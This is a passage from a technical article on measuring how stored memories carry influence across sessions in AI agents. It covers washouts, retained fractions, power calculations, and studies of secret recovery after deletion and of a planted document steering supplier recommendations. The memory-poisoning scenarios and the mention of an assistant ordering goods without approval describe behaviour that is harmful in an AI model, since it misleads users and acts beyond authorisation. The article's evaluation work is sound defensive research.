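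The rule can also delete a large share of derived memories. If users delete a random fraction $p$ of their messages, a memory that the model wrote with $f$ messages in view survives with probability about $(1-p)^f$. With $p=1\%$ and four messages in view, this predicts the loss of 3.9% of derived memories, and Ameur and colleagues measured 3.8%. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, $f$ exceeded 100 and the measured loss was 73%. Deleting that much changes the agent in many ways unrelated to document A.

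Of the four options, only restoring a full snapshot removes influences inside the agent that nobody has located. It also erases everything legitimate the agent has learned since the snapshot was taken, which is acceptable for a test copy but often not for an assistant in daily use.

### The retained fraction

The retained fraction expresses how much of an effect survives a washout:

$$\text{retained fraction}=\frac{\text{behaviour after washout}-\text{baseline}}{\text{behaviour before washout}-\text{baseline}}$$

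A value of 0 means the washout returned the agent to its baseline, and 1 means it removed none of the effect. The baseline comes from control runs, and those used for the numerator must have gone through the same washout.

In the earlier invented example, the rates were 60% for exposed copies and 35% for control copies before both groups lost their memory stores, and 42% and 30% afterwards. The retained fraction is therefore (42 − 30)/(60 − 35), or 0.48.

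A ratio of two noisy differences is very noisy. If each difference has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, a ratio of 0.48 has a standard error of about 0.22, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.9. If the original effect is close to zero, the ratio is meaningless because there was hardly anything to remove. Evaluators should publish both differences alongside the ratio.

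### Curves over lags

To see how an effect changes without any deliberate deletion, the evaluator probes temporary copies of the exposed and control runs at several lags. Dividing the difference at each lag by the difference at lag 1 gives a curve of retained fractions. The raw differences, in percentage points, might look like this (invented figures):

| Curve | Lag 1 | Lag 5 | Lag 10 | Lag 20 |
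|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 25 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| Falling | 25 | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| Delayed | 2 | 3 | 18 | 20 |

A note in a file that the software loads into every session should produce a flat curve. Waiting longer will not help, so the evaluator has to delete the note.

A falling curve suggests that newer records are displacing the note or that summaries are losing it, but the average can hide what happens in individual runs. Suppose each session has a 10% chance of erasing the note completely. The average effect then halves about every 6.6 sessions, producing the falling curve in the table, even though the effect doesn't fade gradually in any single run. At lag 20, about one run in seven still has the full effect and the rest have none. Repeating the probe within each run reveals this pattern, which matters to a firm with only one assistant.

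A delayed curve means the influence reached behaviour late. A background process may have promoted the note into the long-term file, or a scheduled task may have run. The raw differences are easier to interpret here than the retained fraction, which is misleading because dividing 20 points by the 2 points at lag 1 gives a fraction of 10.

### Dormant records

A record can also have no effect at lags 1, 5 and 10 because none of the probes retrieved it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of null result is misleading. They wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that never state a secret but reveal it when combined. After deletion, they asked about each secret in two ways. "Native recovery" used the memory system's own search, while "residual recovery" gave the same model all the surviving relevant records directly.

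In a system that stores and retrieves individual messages, deleting the message that stated the secret cut native recovery from 91–95% to 57–60%, depending on the model, but residual recovery was still 96–99%. When a model then chose ten more messages to delete, native recovery fell to 8–11% and residual recovery to 41–46%. The share of recoverable secrets that the system's own search missed therefore rose from 5–9% before any deletion to 76–82%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that because the cleanup finds records by searching with the deletion request, the records that survive are hard to find, and later questions miss them too.

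These figures show that an agent's failure to mention something is poor evidence that its memory no longer holds it. They do not measure carryover from the deleted message, because a control run in which the user never stated the secret would still contain the other messages that reveal it.

Probes after a washout should therefore include several closely related requests, worded differently, such as the chair question and a request to list furniture suppliers. They should also include unrelated requests, because a line in a file that the software always loads can affect any task. An evaluator who controls the store can also put the surviving records directly into the context of a temporary copy of the agent, to check what the records could do if a search found them.

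### Tallam's experiment

Tallam's experiment reset one channel, the agent's self-description, but this failed to restore the agent's behaviour. The experiment had four conditions. The first two agents had no memory. The control agent's description asked for careful, uncertainty-aware answers, while the second agent's description was edited to ask for concise, decisive ones. The third agent had the edited description plus memories from conversations in which the user repeatedly asked for speed. The fourth kept those memories but had the original description restored.

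All four agents used gpt-4.1-mini and answered five questions on security, finance, legal and engineering decisions, such as whether to install an urgent patch with incomplete information. A second model, gpt-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five scales. The averages were:

| Condition | Decisive style | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current description |
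|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description and memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

For decisive style, the retained fraction is (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0), or 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.65 for bias to action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, so the result depends on the trait measured. The third agent scored 7 for decisive style, the top of the scale, so 0.68 is too high if its true score was above 7. With five questions, a one-point change in one of the restored agent's answers changes the fraction by 0.04, and Tallam gives no confidence interval.

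The larger problem is that the experiment lacks the arm mentioned earlier, in which an agent has the same conversations under the original description. One of the user's messages asked the agent to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness", and an agent in that arm might have stored this and also scored 5.4. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that restoring the description does not restore the control agent's behaviour while these memories remain. It also lacks an arm with neutral memories of the same length, so some of the difference could come from the extra text in the context window.

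Tallam followed this with a pilot on gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and three random seeds, and measured how far each answer was from the control agent's answer to the same task. With embeddings used to compare meaning, the retained fractions were 0.78 and 0.80. Two features of the design weaken this evidence. The control answer's distance from itself is always zero, so the calculation never subtracts the noise floor. The memories were also the same 50 technical questions and answers whatever the description, so nothing in the restored agent's input depended on the edit. Its distance from the control therefore reflects the effect of adding 50 items to the context, plus noise. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate surviving influence from a general reaction to added text.

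An arm that restores the description and also clears the memory would be uninformative in this experiment, because the hosted models keep nothing between calls. The conditions differ only in the description and the memory, so with the original description and an empty memory, the model receives exactly the same input as the control. The true difference is therefore zero, and any observed difference is noise. Tallam noticed this while planning a larger study, and decided instead to compare restored agents with and without the memory, and to add an arm with irrelevant filler of equal length.

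Clearing everything is more informative when an agent has files, schedules and caches that the evaluator may have overlooked. If the agent still behaved differently from the control after the reset, that would mean the reset had missed a channel.

### Studies of deletion in agent memory

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in 50 chat histories and tried to extract them after various kinds of deletion. There are about 5.6 billion possible codes, so the chance of guessing one is effectively zero. When the system stored the raw conversation, deleting the text cut extraction from 79% to zero with the model Gemma 3 12B. When it stored summaries of key facts, deleting only the raw text left the rate at 21%. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate for stored summaries was 20% without deletion and 22% after it. Rewriting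 the summaries, purging the code everywhere and replacing it with a redaction marker each brought extraction to zero.

Those zeros are less certain than the published intervals of 0 to 0 suggest, because resampling a set of zeros can only produce more zeros. With no extractions in 50 histories, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test also counted only exact copies of a code, so it would miss a preference for a supplier that survived as a paraphrase. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that the study did not test whether deleted information reappears over time.

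*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison of exposed and control runs. One agent received a secret and built a summary of its memory, and then the original record was deleted. A matched agent went through the same steps with a neutral message instead. A single direct question to Qwen2.5-7B recovered the secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 with unfamiliar names and formats. The matched agents never produced it. Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record reduced recovery to zero.

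The summary in this benchmark was a word-for-word copy of the records, so the secret was certain to survive, and the test measured whether the model would repeat it. A second, more demanding experiment stored the three parts of each secret separately, with a public rule for combining them, and three models still reconstructed 62–99% of the secrets. Saleh and colleagues note that they had no comparison agent that received the secret and kept the record. Without that comparison, nobody can calculate a retained fraction, because 68% might be all that the model could recall before the deletion.

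They also found that a scoring error can produce a zero. Two models put their answers in the format the prompt requested, but the scoring program looked for the answer somewhere else. It recorded no recoveries for either model, although the secret appeared in 77 of one model's 104 replies and 78 of the other's.

The retained fraction can be calculated from Ohrimenko's tests because they measure accuracy before deletion, after deletion and for a model with no memory. With gpt-4.1-nano, an agent that kept its whole conversation and was simply asked to forget personal facts went from 100% correct answers about them to 96%. The model without memory scored 1%, so the retained fraction was 0.96. With DeLLM, which also deletes derived replies, accuracy fell to 2.5%, a retained fraction of about 0.02. In a second dataset of facts about fictitious authors, DeLLM's accuracy with gpt-5-nano fell from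 92.5% to only 37.5%, but the model without memory scored 35% by guessing, so guessing could account for most of the remaining accuracy.

Asking an agent to forget a fact can make it more likely to recall that fact. The ordinary gpt-5-nano agent's accuracy on the facts about authors rose from 89% to 95% after the requests to forget them. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because each request repeated the fact and placed it closer to the question.

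*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken requests to forget more broadly, with 135 requests in 50 long dialogues. In a control version of each dialogue, small talk replaced the request. A system earned credit for forgetting a fact only if it recalled that fact in the control version, so a system that never stored the fact could not appear to delete it. None of the six memory systems fully satisfied more than 1.5% of the requests. That criterion is very strict, since one leak under an adversarial question or one lost unrelated fact counts as a failure. Results on the simpler measures were also poor. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the memory system Mem0 recalled 90% of the facts in the control version but correctly treated only 8.5% as forgotten after a request.

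Much of this failure happened before any deletion. The simplest system stored the request as one more message, and others had no way to act on it during the conversation. The results are a reason not to use a spoken request as a washout, but they do not show that deletion fails when an evaluator removes records directly.

Ameur and colleagues tested what someone could recover after stealing all the stored files and current encryption keys. Ordinary deletion left 70 of 71 secrets recoverable. Encrypting each record with its own key and destroying that key still left 67, mostly because the derived memories had different keys. When the keys of derived memories depended on the keys of their sources, no secrets were recoverable. After ordinary deletion, some secrets remained in backups, unused database pages and a history table into which Mem0 copies the text of deleted memories. These copies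 matter for privacy, but they affect an agent's behaviour only if the agent can read them, as an assistant with broad access to the file system might.

### Validating a washout

An evaluator should test a washout before relying on it, preferably on copies of the agent. The test needs four comparisons between exposed and control runs:

| Treatment of both groups | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
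|---|---|---|
| No washout | A clear difference | The probe can't detect the effect, so the test says nothing about the washout |
| Washout, plus a harmless marker that it should leave alone | A clear effect of the marker | The agent has stopped using its memory, or is refusing to answer |
| Full restoration from a snapshot | No difference beyond noise | The snapshot is incomplete, or one run is affecting another |
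| Washout | A difference within the agreed margin | Some of the influence remains |

The marker is a positive control, something the evaluator knows will persist. For example, the evaluator could add a line about a preferred caterer to a file that the washout does not touch, before the washout and in the exposed runs only. If the agent ignores that line afterwards, its failure to mention the furniture supplier is weak evidence that the washout worked. A model can fail to use information that is available to it. When Xie and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the whole conversation instead of a memory system, it failed 81 questions about facts that nobody had asked it to forget. In 66 of those cases, it replied that it didn't have the information.

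The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, based on how much remaining influence would matter. A firm might accept a difference of up to 5 percentage points in how often the assistant recommends the supplier. If the original effect was 25 points, this is a retained fraction of 0.2. The washout passes only if the whole confidence interval for the remaining difference lies within 5 points of zero, as in an equivalence test. An estimate of 2 points with an interval from −6 to 10 would not pass, even though it is not significantly different from zero.

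Passing the test shows that a washout works only for the inputs, channels and requests tested. A washout that removes document A might not remove a malicious record designed to survive cleaning, and clearing stored text does not reverse changes that retraining made to the model's weights. If nobody can copy a shared assistant, the evaluator can validate the washout on a test installation with the same software and a similarly full memory, then use it between the blocks of the live switchback experiment.

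## How many runs a carryover test needs

An evaluator needs a narrow enough confidence interval to validate a washout or draw any other conclusion about carryover. The width depends mostly on the number of independent runs. Each run takes a lot of work because it includes every session from exposure to probe, so an evaluator might do only a few runs and ask the final question many times in each. Whether this works depends on how much of the variation is between runs and how much is between repeated answers within a run.

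### Which repetition reduces which variation

| Source of variation | Repetition that averages it out | Repetition that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the probe's answer | More answers to the probe, from temporary copies | Scoring the same answer again |
| Random sampling in earlier sessions, such as which notes the agent saves | More runs | More answers at the end of one run |
| Task order | More runs, each in a new random order | More runs in the same order |
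| Choice of tasks and probes | More tasks and more questions | More answers to the same question |
| Starting memory | Snapshots of more assistants | More copies of one snapshot |
| Judge error | Scoring again, if the errors are random | Any repetition with the same judge, if the errors are consistent |

Task order can affect results more than the model's random sampling does. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that learns when an agent should search, merge or delete its memories. The agent's memory grew as it worked through ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks. Across five runs that varied both order and sampling, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points from order and 1.1 from sampling. Order therefore accounts for 73% of the combined variance (3.24 of 4.45).

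Repeating one order five times would miss the 73% of the variance that comes from order. The five results would differ only through sampling, so the standard error would appear to be 0.5 points when it is actually 1.9. Five runs in five different orders would have a standard error of 0.9 points. These figures are rough because the variance estimates behind them come from only five runs.

Most of the paper's results come from a single run per configuration. In the five-run comparison, the program scored 67.9 ± 2.1 and G-Memory, the memory system it controls, scored 59.7 ± 2.8. The paper doesn't define the ±, but the two components imply a standard deviation of 2.1 for the program. If the ± is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. An 8-point gap is then probably real, but the 0.8-point gap in another agent framework (71.0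 to 70.2) could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues call such small differences descriptive only.

A carryover test can avoid much of this variation by giving the exposed and control copies the same task order, so that any effect the order has on both copies cancels out when they are compared. Each new pair of copies should still get a new order, because the carryover itself may depend on the order.

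The choice of probes adds uncertainty if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond them. *New Report*, a summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across all similar questions. The second has a wider uncertainty interval because a different selection of questions could have given a different result. The summary describes two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged about 83%. On one, models answered each question fairly consistently but varied more between questions, so adding questions would help most. The other showed the reverse, so repeating each question would help most.

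Judge error is often a minor source of noise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how fine-tuning changes behaviour such as accepting human oversight. When the same judge model scored 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Judge error accounted for 2–16% of the variability in a comparison. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than improving the judge.

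Kaplan also argues that a judge's consistent biases cancel when it scores both groups, but with yes/no labels they cancel only partly. Suppose a judge misses 10% of real recommendations and reports one in 5% of the answers that have none. True rates of 36% and 20% would then appear as 35.6% and 22%, shrinking the difference from 16 percentage points to 13.6.

### The sample size for two rates

In the four-sequence example, assistants that read document B in session 2 recommended the supplier 36% of the time if they had read document A in session 1, and 20% if they had read document B. For rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and one answer per run, the number of independent runs needed in each arm is approximately

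$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 36% and 20%, the numerator is 7.85 × 0.3904 and the denominator is 0.0256, giving about 120 runs per arm. To detect a difference half as large, such as 28% versus 20%, the evaluator would need about 444 runs per arm.

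The same constants give the smallest effect that a finished study could reliably have detected, which is 2.8 standard errors. Kaplan reports this figure for each comparison and notes that 90% power requires multiplying it by 1.16. The smallest detectable effect depends on the baseline, because rates near 0 or 100% vary less. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could detect a change of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, but the change had to be at least about 6.5 to 11 points in models that gave it 63–85% of the time.

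### Several answers from each run

Five answers from the same run share whatever the agent wrote to memory during that run, so they carry less information than answers from five separate runs. If any two answers from a run have correlation $\rho$, taking $m$ answers per run multiplies the number of answers needed by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$. With five answers per run and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. An evaluator who would need 120 runs per arm with one answer each then needs 360 answers per arm, which take 72 runs.

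| Answers per run | Runs per arm | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 90 | 180 |
| 5 | 72 | 360 |
| 10 | 66 | 660 |
| 20 | 63 | 1,260 |

The test needs at least 60 runs, which is 120 times the correlation ($\rho=0.5$), however many answers are collected per run. The total cost is lowest with about $\sqrt{(C/c)(1-\rho)/\rho}$ answers per run, where $C$ is the cost of a run without its probes and $c$ is the cost of one probe. At this correlation, five answers per run are best if a run without its probes costs 25 times as much as a probe.

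Evaluators can't assume that the correlation is 0.5. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of code editing by language models, repeated each of 36 tasks 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and outcome, which implies correlations of about 0.12 to 0.95. In the worst case, 468 paired comparisons gave only as much information as about 38 independent ones. The original power calculation had treated them as independent, and the paper concludes that only more tasks, not more repetitions, would have increased the power.

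### What pairing saves

When the evaluator starts an exposed and a control copy from each of many snapshots, the sample size depends on how much the differences within pairs vary. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the standard deviations of run scores in the two arms and $r$ the correlation between the scores of paired copies. The number of pairs needed to detect a difference $\delta$ is

$$n_{\text{pairs}}=\frac{7.85\,s_d^2}{\delta^2},\qquad s_d^2=s_1^2+s_2^2-2r s_1 s_2.$$

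With five answers per run, as above, the run scores have standard deviations of 37 and 31 points. If $r=0.5$, then $s_d$ is 34.5 points and the evaluator needs 37 pairs, or 74 runs, compared with 144 runs without pairing.

Pairing reduces the number of runs needed only if paired copies share something that differs from pair to pair, such as the starting memory or the task order. If every run starts from the same memory snapshot and follows the same task order, pairing doesn't reduce that number, because there are no such differences to remove.

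Medical investigators have the same reason to plan for variation within participants. In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) extended a widely used set of reporting rules for randomised trials to crossover trials. They asked investigators to show that their sample size accounts for this variation. In a review they cite, only 23 of 75 trials of drugs for chronic pain clearly did so. Ignoring the variation usually makes a trial larger than necessary.

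For yes/no outcomes, Dwan and colleagues recommend showing how the paired results match up. With one answer per run and 85 pairs, the table might look like this (invented figures):

| | Control copy recommends the supplier | Control copy does not |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed copy recommends the supplier | 11 | 20 |
| Exposed copy does not | 6 | 48 |

The estimated carryover is (20 − 6)/85, or 16 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the 26 pairs whose copies disagree. If document A had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur about 0.9% of the time. To plan another test, the next evaluator needs the correlation between copies, which can't be calculated from the totals alone (31 of 85 and 17 of 85).

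### Analysing by run

Treating all 360 answers per arm as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$. A test at the nominal 5% level would then give false positives about 26% of the time. Kaplan cites an estimate that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

In SocCogEval, the experiment on groups of eight conversing agents, Zheng and colleagues compare agents that had both a brief and interaction with agents that had neither. Analysing individual agents gives p-values of 0.007 and 0.002 in the two scenarios. Counting each run once gives 0.030 and 0.055, so the difference in the second scenario is no longer significant at the 5% level.

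The simplest correct analysis reduces each run to one score, subtracts the control score from the exposed score in each pair, and calculates a t-interval for the average difference. It requires no model of how answers within a run relate to one another.

A cluster bootstrap instead draws whole pairs at random with replacement, keeping all of each pair's answers, and calculates the average. It repeats this thousands of times. The method is convenient for complicated scores but unreliable with few runs. With three pairs, its standard error is about 18% too small, even without other problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating coding agents, cites a 2018 study of random seeds that found false positives from the bootstrap in small samples and favoured Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances.

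Mixed models estimate the effect of the exposure together with the variation between snapshots, runs and questions. They are useful when some runs lack answers or when the evaluator wants to know which kind of repetition to add next. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends them partly because they separate these sources of variance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that in the simple case of two language models, they reproduce the standard paired and clustered estimates. They require extra assumptions, which are difficult to check with a dozen runs.

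An exact permutation test, such as SocCogEval's, requires the fewest assumptions. With three exposed and three control runs, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and the most extreme result has an equally extreme counterpart in the opposite direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so no result, however large, can be significant at the 5% level. Zheng and colleagues got exactly 0.10 in both scenarios when they switched off part of their memory system and compared three runs with three.

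Four runs per arm lower the minimum p-value to 0.029. In a paired design, the evaluator can swap labels only within pairs, so three pairs give a minimum of 0.25, and at least six are needed to get below 0.05.

### Claiming that there is no carryover

To support a claim of no carryover, the evaluator sets a margin in advance, as when validating a washout. The evaluator then usually runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out carryover above the margin and one to rule out carryover below its negative. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between these two limits. Requiring the 95% interval to lie between them is stricter.

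Showing that any carryover is smaller than a margin $\Delta$ can take far more runs than detecting a large effect. If there is no carryover, an 80% chance of showing this requires about $8.57\,s_d^2/\Delta^2$ pairs. With both arms at 20%, five answers per run and the same correlations as before, $s_d$ is 31 points. A margin of 10 points then requires 83 pairs, and a margin of 5 points requires 329, almost nine times as many as the evaluator needed to detect a 16-point effect.

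For studies that find no change, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. This is more useful than "no significant difference" because readers can judge whether the range is small enough for their purposes, but the bound applies only to the conditions tested. For example, one model that Kaplan fine-tuned on mostly harmful medical advice reasoned step by step before answering questions about self-interest. It gave the desired answer only 1.2 points less often than a model trained on correct advice, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +1.4. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30 points.

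An evaluator can put an upper limit on an outcome's rate even if the outcome never occurs in the test. For 60 independent runs with no events, the limit is the rate $p$ at which that result would have only a 5% chance. Solving $(1-p)^{60}=0.05$ gives 4.9%, close to the rule of thumb $3/n$. If these were exposed runs, this is also an upper limit on harmful carryover, because exposure cannot raise the rate by more than the rate in exposed runs.

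### Rare and severe outcomes

Some outcomes, such as an assistant ordering goods without approval, matter even at rates well below 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs in which the outcome never occurs, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. These bounds assume that the test runs resemble real use, which is hard to justify when the dangerous behaviour depends on an unusual request.

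Detecting an increase also takes many runs. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 0.5% rate with 80% power takes roughly 860 runs per arm. With equal arms of 60 runs or more, an exact two-sided test needs at least six events to reach the 5% level, even if all of them occur in exposed runs.

Evaluators can reduce the number of runs needed by measuring an earlier, more common step, such as drafting an order, or by choosing probes that make the outcome more likely. Both methods improve the chance of finding carryover, but neither shows how often the outcome occurs in ordinary use, since an agent that drafts more orders may still ask for approval every time. A single severe event deserves investigation whatever the test's p-value. The evaluator can repeat that run many times from the restored snapshot, with and without the exposure.

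### Many lags, many probes and early looks

Testing five probes at each of four lags gives 20 chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent and nothing carried over, the probability of at least one significant result would be 64%. The best protection is to name one lag and one outcome as the primary comparison before starting.

For the rest, Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. It compares the smallest of 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which suits exploratory work. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies either method to every comparison, so that users can't correct only for the ones they decide to report. Correction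 also increases the number of runs needed. The evaluator would need 70 pairs instead of 37 to detect a 16-point effect at a level of 0.05/20.

Results at different lags come from the same runs, so they tend to rise and fall together. A permutation test can account for this correlation, while Holm's procedure does not. The evaluator shuffles the exposed and control labels of whole runs, records the largest standardised difference across all lags, and repeats this thousands of times. An observed standardised difference counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of those maxima.

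Liu and Zhong's step-by-step test of carryover horizons needs no such correction because its hypotheses are nested. For example, if nothing lasts beyond two sessions, nothing lasts beyond three. The hypotheses in separate tests at each lag aren't nested, so stopping at the first non-significant test could miss a delayed effect.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they are significant also creates false positives. Five equally spaced checks at the 5% level raise the overall false-positive rate to about 14%. Requiring p < 0.016 at every check restores it to 5%, but the maximum sample must be about 23% larger. Stopping because the snapshots are faulty is harmless if the evaluator decides to stop without comparing the arms.

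The variances for the sample-size calculation can be estimated from a pilot, but estimates from a small pilot are imprecise. With ten pairs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and the required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation. Planning with a value towards the upper end of that range is safer.

### What to report

No established checklist covers carryover in agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance in early 2026, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge. The CONSORT extension for crossover trials is more specific, and most of its items have a direct equivalent:

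| Item for crossover trials | Equivalent for agents |
|---|---|
| Number and length of periods, and any washout | Number of sessions, lags, and any washout with its validation |
| Sample size that allows for variability within participants | Expected standard deviation of paired differences, and its source |
| Participants and losses in each sequence and period | Runs started, broken off and analysed, by arm and lag |
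| Baseline measurements by sequence and period | Memory size and probe results before the exposure |
| Effect and interval from comparisons within participants | Average paired difference between runs, with its interval |
| Correlation between a participant's outcomes | Correlation between paired copies and between answers from one run |
| Multiple analyses | Every lag, probe and outcome tested, including those with no effect |

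Dwan and colleagues advise against the preliminary carryover test in AB/BA trials, but an evaluation of agents has to report carryover because carryover is the effect being measured. The evaluation should also report the exact model version, the memory software and settings, and the judge's instructions, since a change in any of them could change the effect.

### A hypothetical plan for the supplier example

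Every setting and result in this plan is invented. The evaluator wants to know whether an office assistant that reads document A instead of document B is more likely to recommend the supplier for desk chairs five sessions later, with no washout.

1. **Outcomes.** The primary outcome is the share of five answers at lag 5 that recommend the supplier. Secondary outcomes are the same share at lags 1, 10 and 20, with Holm's correction, and any order placed without approval.
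2. **Decision rule.** The evaluator will report carryover if the 95% interval excludes zero, and practical absence if the 90% interval lies within 10 points of zero. If neither happens, the result is inconclusive.
3. **Sample size.** Detecting 16 points takes 37 pairs, but a fair chance of establishing absence takes 83. The larger number decides, and the evaluator rounds it up to 90.
4. **Runs.** The evaluator takes snapshots of 90 test assistants with different work histories and starts two copies of each. Random assignment decides which copy reads document A. Each pair then gets its own random order of ordinary tasks, the same for both copies, and the evaluator mixes exposed and control runs on the servers.
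5. **Probes.** At each lag, five temporary copies of each run answer five wordings of the chair question. A program records which supplier each answer recommends, and a person who doesn't know the arms checks 100 answers.
6. **Missing answers.** If a run breaks off, its missing answers count as no recommendation. The evaluator reports these runs by arm and repeats the analysis without the affected pairs.
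7. **Analysis.** The evaluator calculates a t-interval from the 90 paired differences and checks it by randomly swapping labels within pairs. Nobody compares the arms before all the runs are complete.

At lag 5, exposed copies recommend the supplier in 149 of 450 answers (33%) and control copies in 95 of 450 (21%). The paired differences have a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so the standard error is $34/\sqrt{90}$, or 3.6 points. Two exposed runs and one control run ended early, and leaving out their pairs barely changes the estimate.

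The evaluator reports carryover of 12 percentage points at lag 5, with a 95% interval from 5 to 19 (p = 0.001). The difference is 15 points at lag 1 and 9 points at lag 10, and both remain significant after Holm's correction. At lag 20 the difference is 5 points, with an uncorrected 95% interval from −2 to 12 and a 90% interval from −1 to 11. This is inconclusive, so the evaluator can't claim the effect has ended by then. None of the 90 exposed runs placed an order without approval, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.3%.

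## Carryover from ordinary stored experience

In the supplier trial, the evaluator chooses the document that the assistant reads, but most of what an agent stores comes from ordinary work, such as past conversations and its own solutions to earlier tasks. These records can also change the agent's later behaviour, even without an attacker or a persuasive article. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure the size of these changes, though some give much stronger evidence than others that the stored content caused them.

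### The same records in two orders

A memory system with limited space has to discard material, and what it discards can depend on the order in which records arrive. In RoutePrism, Xu and colleagues built each user's memory twice, once with the records in their original order and once in reverse. They kept the records' text and dates the same, and used the same model to answer questions afterwards. The sessions were already over, so reversing the records could affect only what the memory program kept. Randomising the order of live sessions would also change how the agent acts in them.

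The main test used 63 multiple-choice questions about 29 simulated users, each with four to seven past conversations. In one example, a user describes the joy of making a budget with friends and later discusses other financial activities. The memory program, called a compactor, groups similar records and keeps only the last one to arrive in each group. It keeps the later conversation when the records arrive in their original order, and the one about the budget when they arrive in reverse. The agent can answer a question about making the budget only with the memory built in reverse order.

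On average, only 5.7% of the sources that appeared in either of the compactor's two memories appeared in both, compared with 16.6% for a simpler program that keeps the three latest records. For both programs, answers differed between the two orders far more often than between repeated runs of a single prompt. Reversing the order raised the compactor's accuracy by 44 percentage points (95% interval 26 to 61), but the simpler program's by only 3 points (−18 to 24). The simpler program's gains on some questions cancelled its losses on others, so comparing only its two accuracy scores would have missed the effect of order on its answers.

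Reversing the order helped the compactor because the useful records tended to come early, and a rule that keeps the last arrival discards early records. On a second benchmark, with histories of 38 to 62 sessions and a program that kept the latest eight, the original order did better (20.6% correct against 8.1% reversed), so neither order is better in general.

### Restoring one record

To find out whether the lost records mattered, Xu and colleagues took questions where one order kept a record that supported the correct answer and the other order lost it. They then compared four versions of the prompt:

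| Record in the prompt | Compactor | Three latest records |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting record present | 87.5% | 94.0% |
| Supporting record absent | 21.0% | 26.9% |
| Supporting record restored | 88.1% | 91.7% |
| Non-supporting record put in instead | 28.0% | 16.7% |

Each question had four options, so without the supporting record the model did about as well as guessing. Restoring the record raised accuracy by 67 points with the compactor and 65 with the simpler program.

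The replacement condition works like a placebo. Restoring a record involves removing another record, inserting new text at a particular place and changing the prompt, and any of these might alter an answer. The replacement prompt has the same changes, the same number of records and the same length, but the inserted record does not support the answer. Since replacement recovered little or nothing, the effect of restoring a record must come from its content.

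With the compactor, putting the record back recreated the original prompt exactly in 62 of 66 cases, so the "restored" condition mostly repeated the "present" measurement and adds less evidence than it seems to. The two prompts always differed with the simpler program, so its 65 points are better evidence that restoration works.

The result held for four proprietary models, which recovered between 67 and 81 points with the compactor. The small open model Qwen3-8B recovered only 21 points, and it scored 14 points higher after restoration than after replacement, with an interval from −7 to 34. It received the same records as the others but made less use of them. On the longer histories, 24 questions met the conditions for the test. The main model answered all of them correctly with the record, none without it, all after restoration and one after replacement.

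### How far RoutePrism's result generalises

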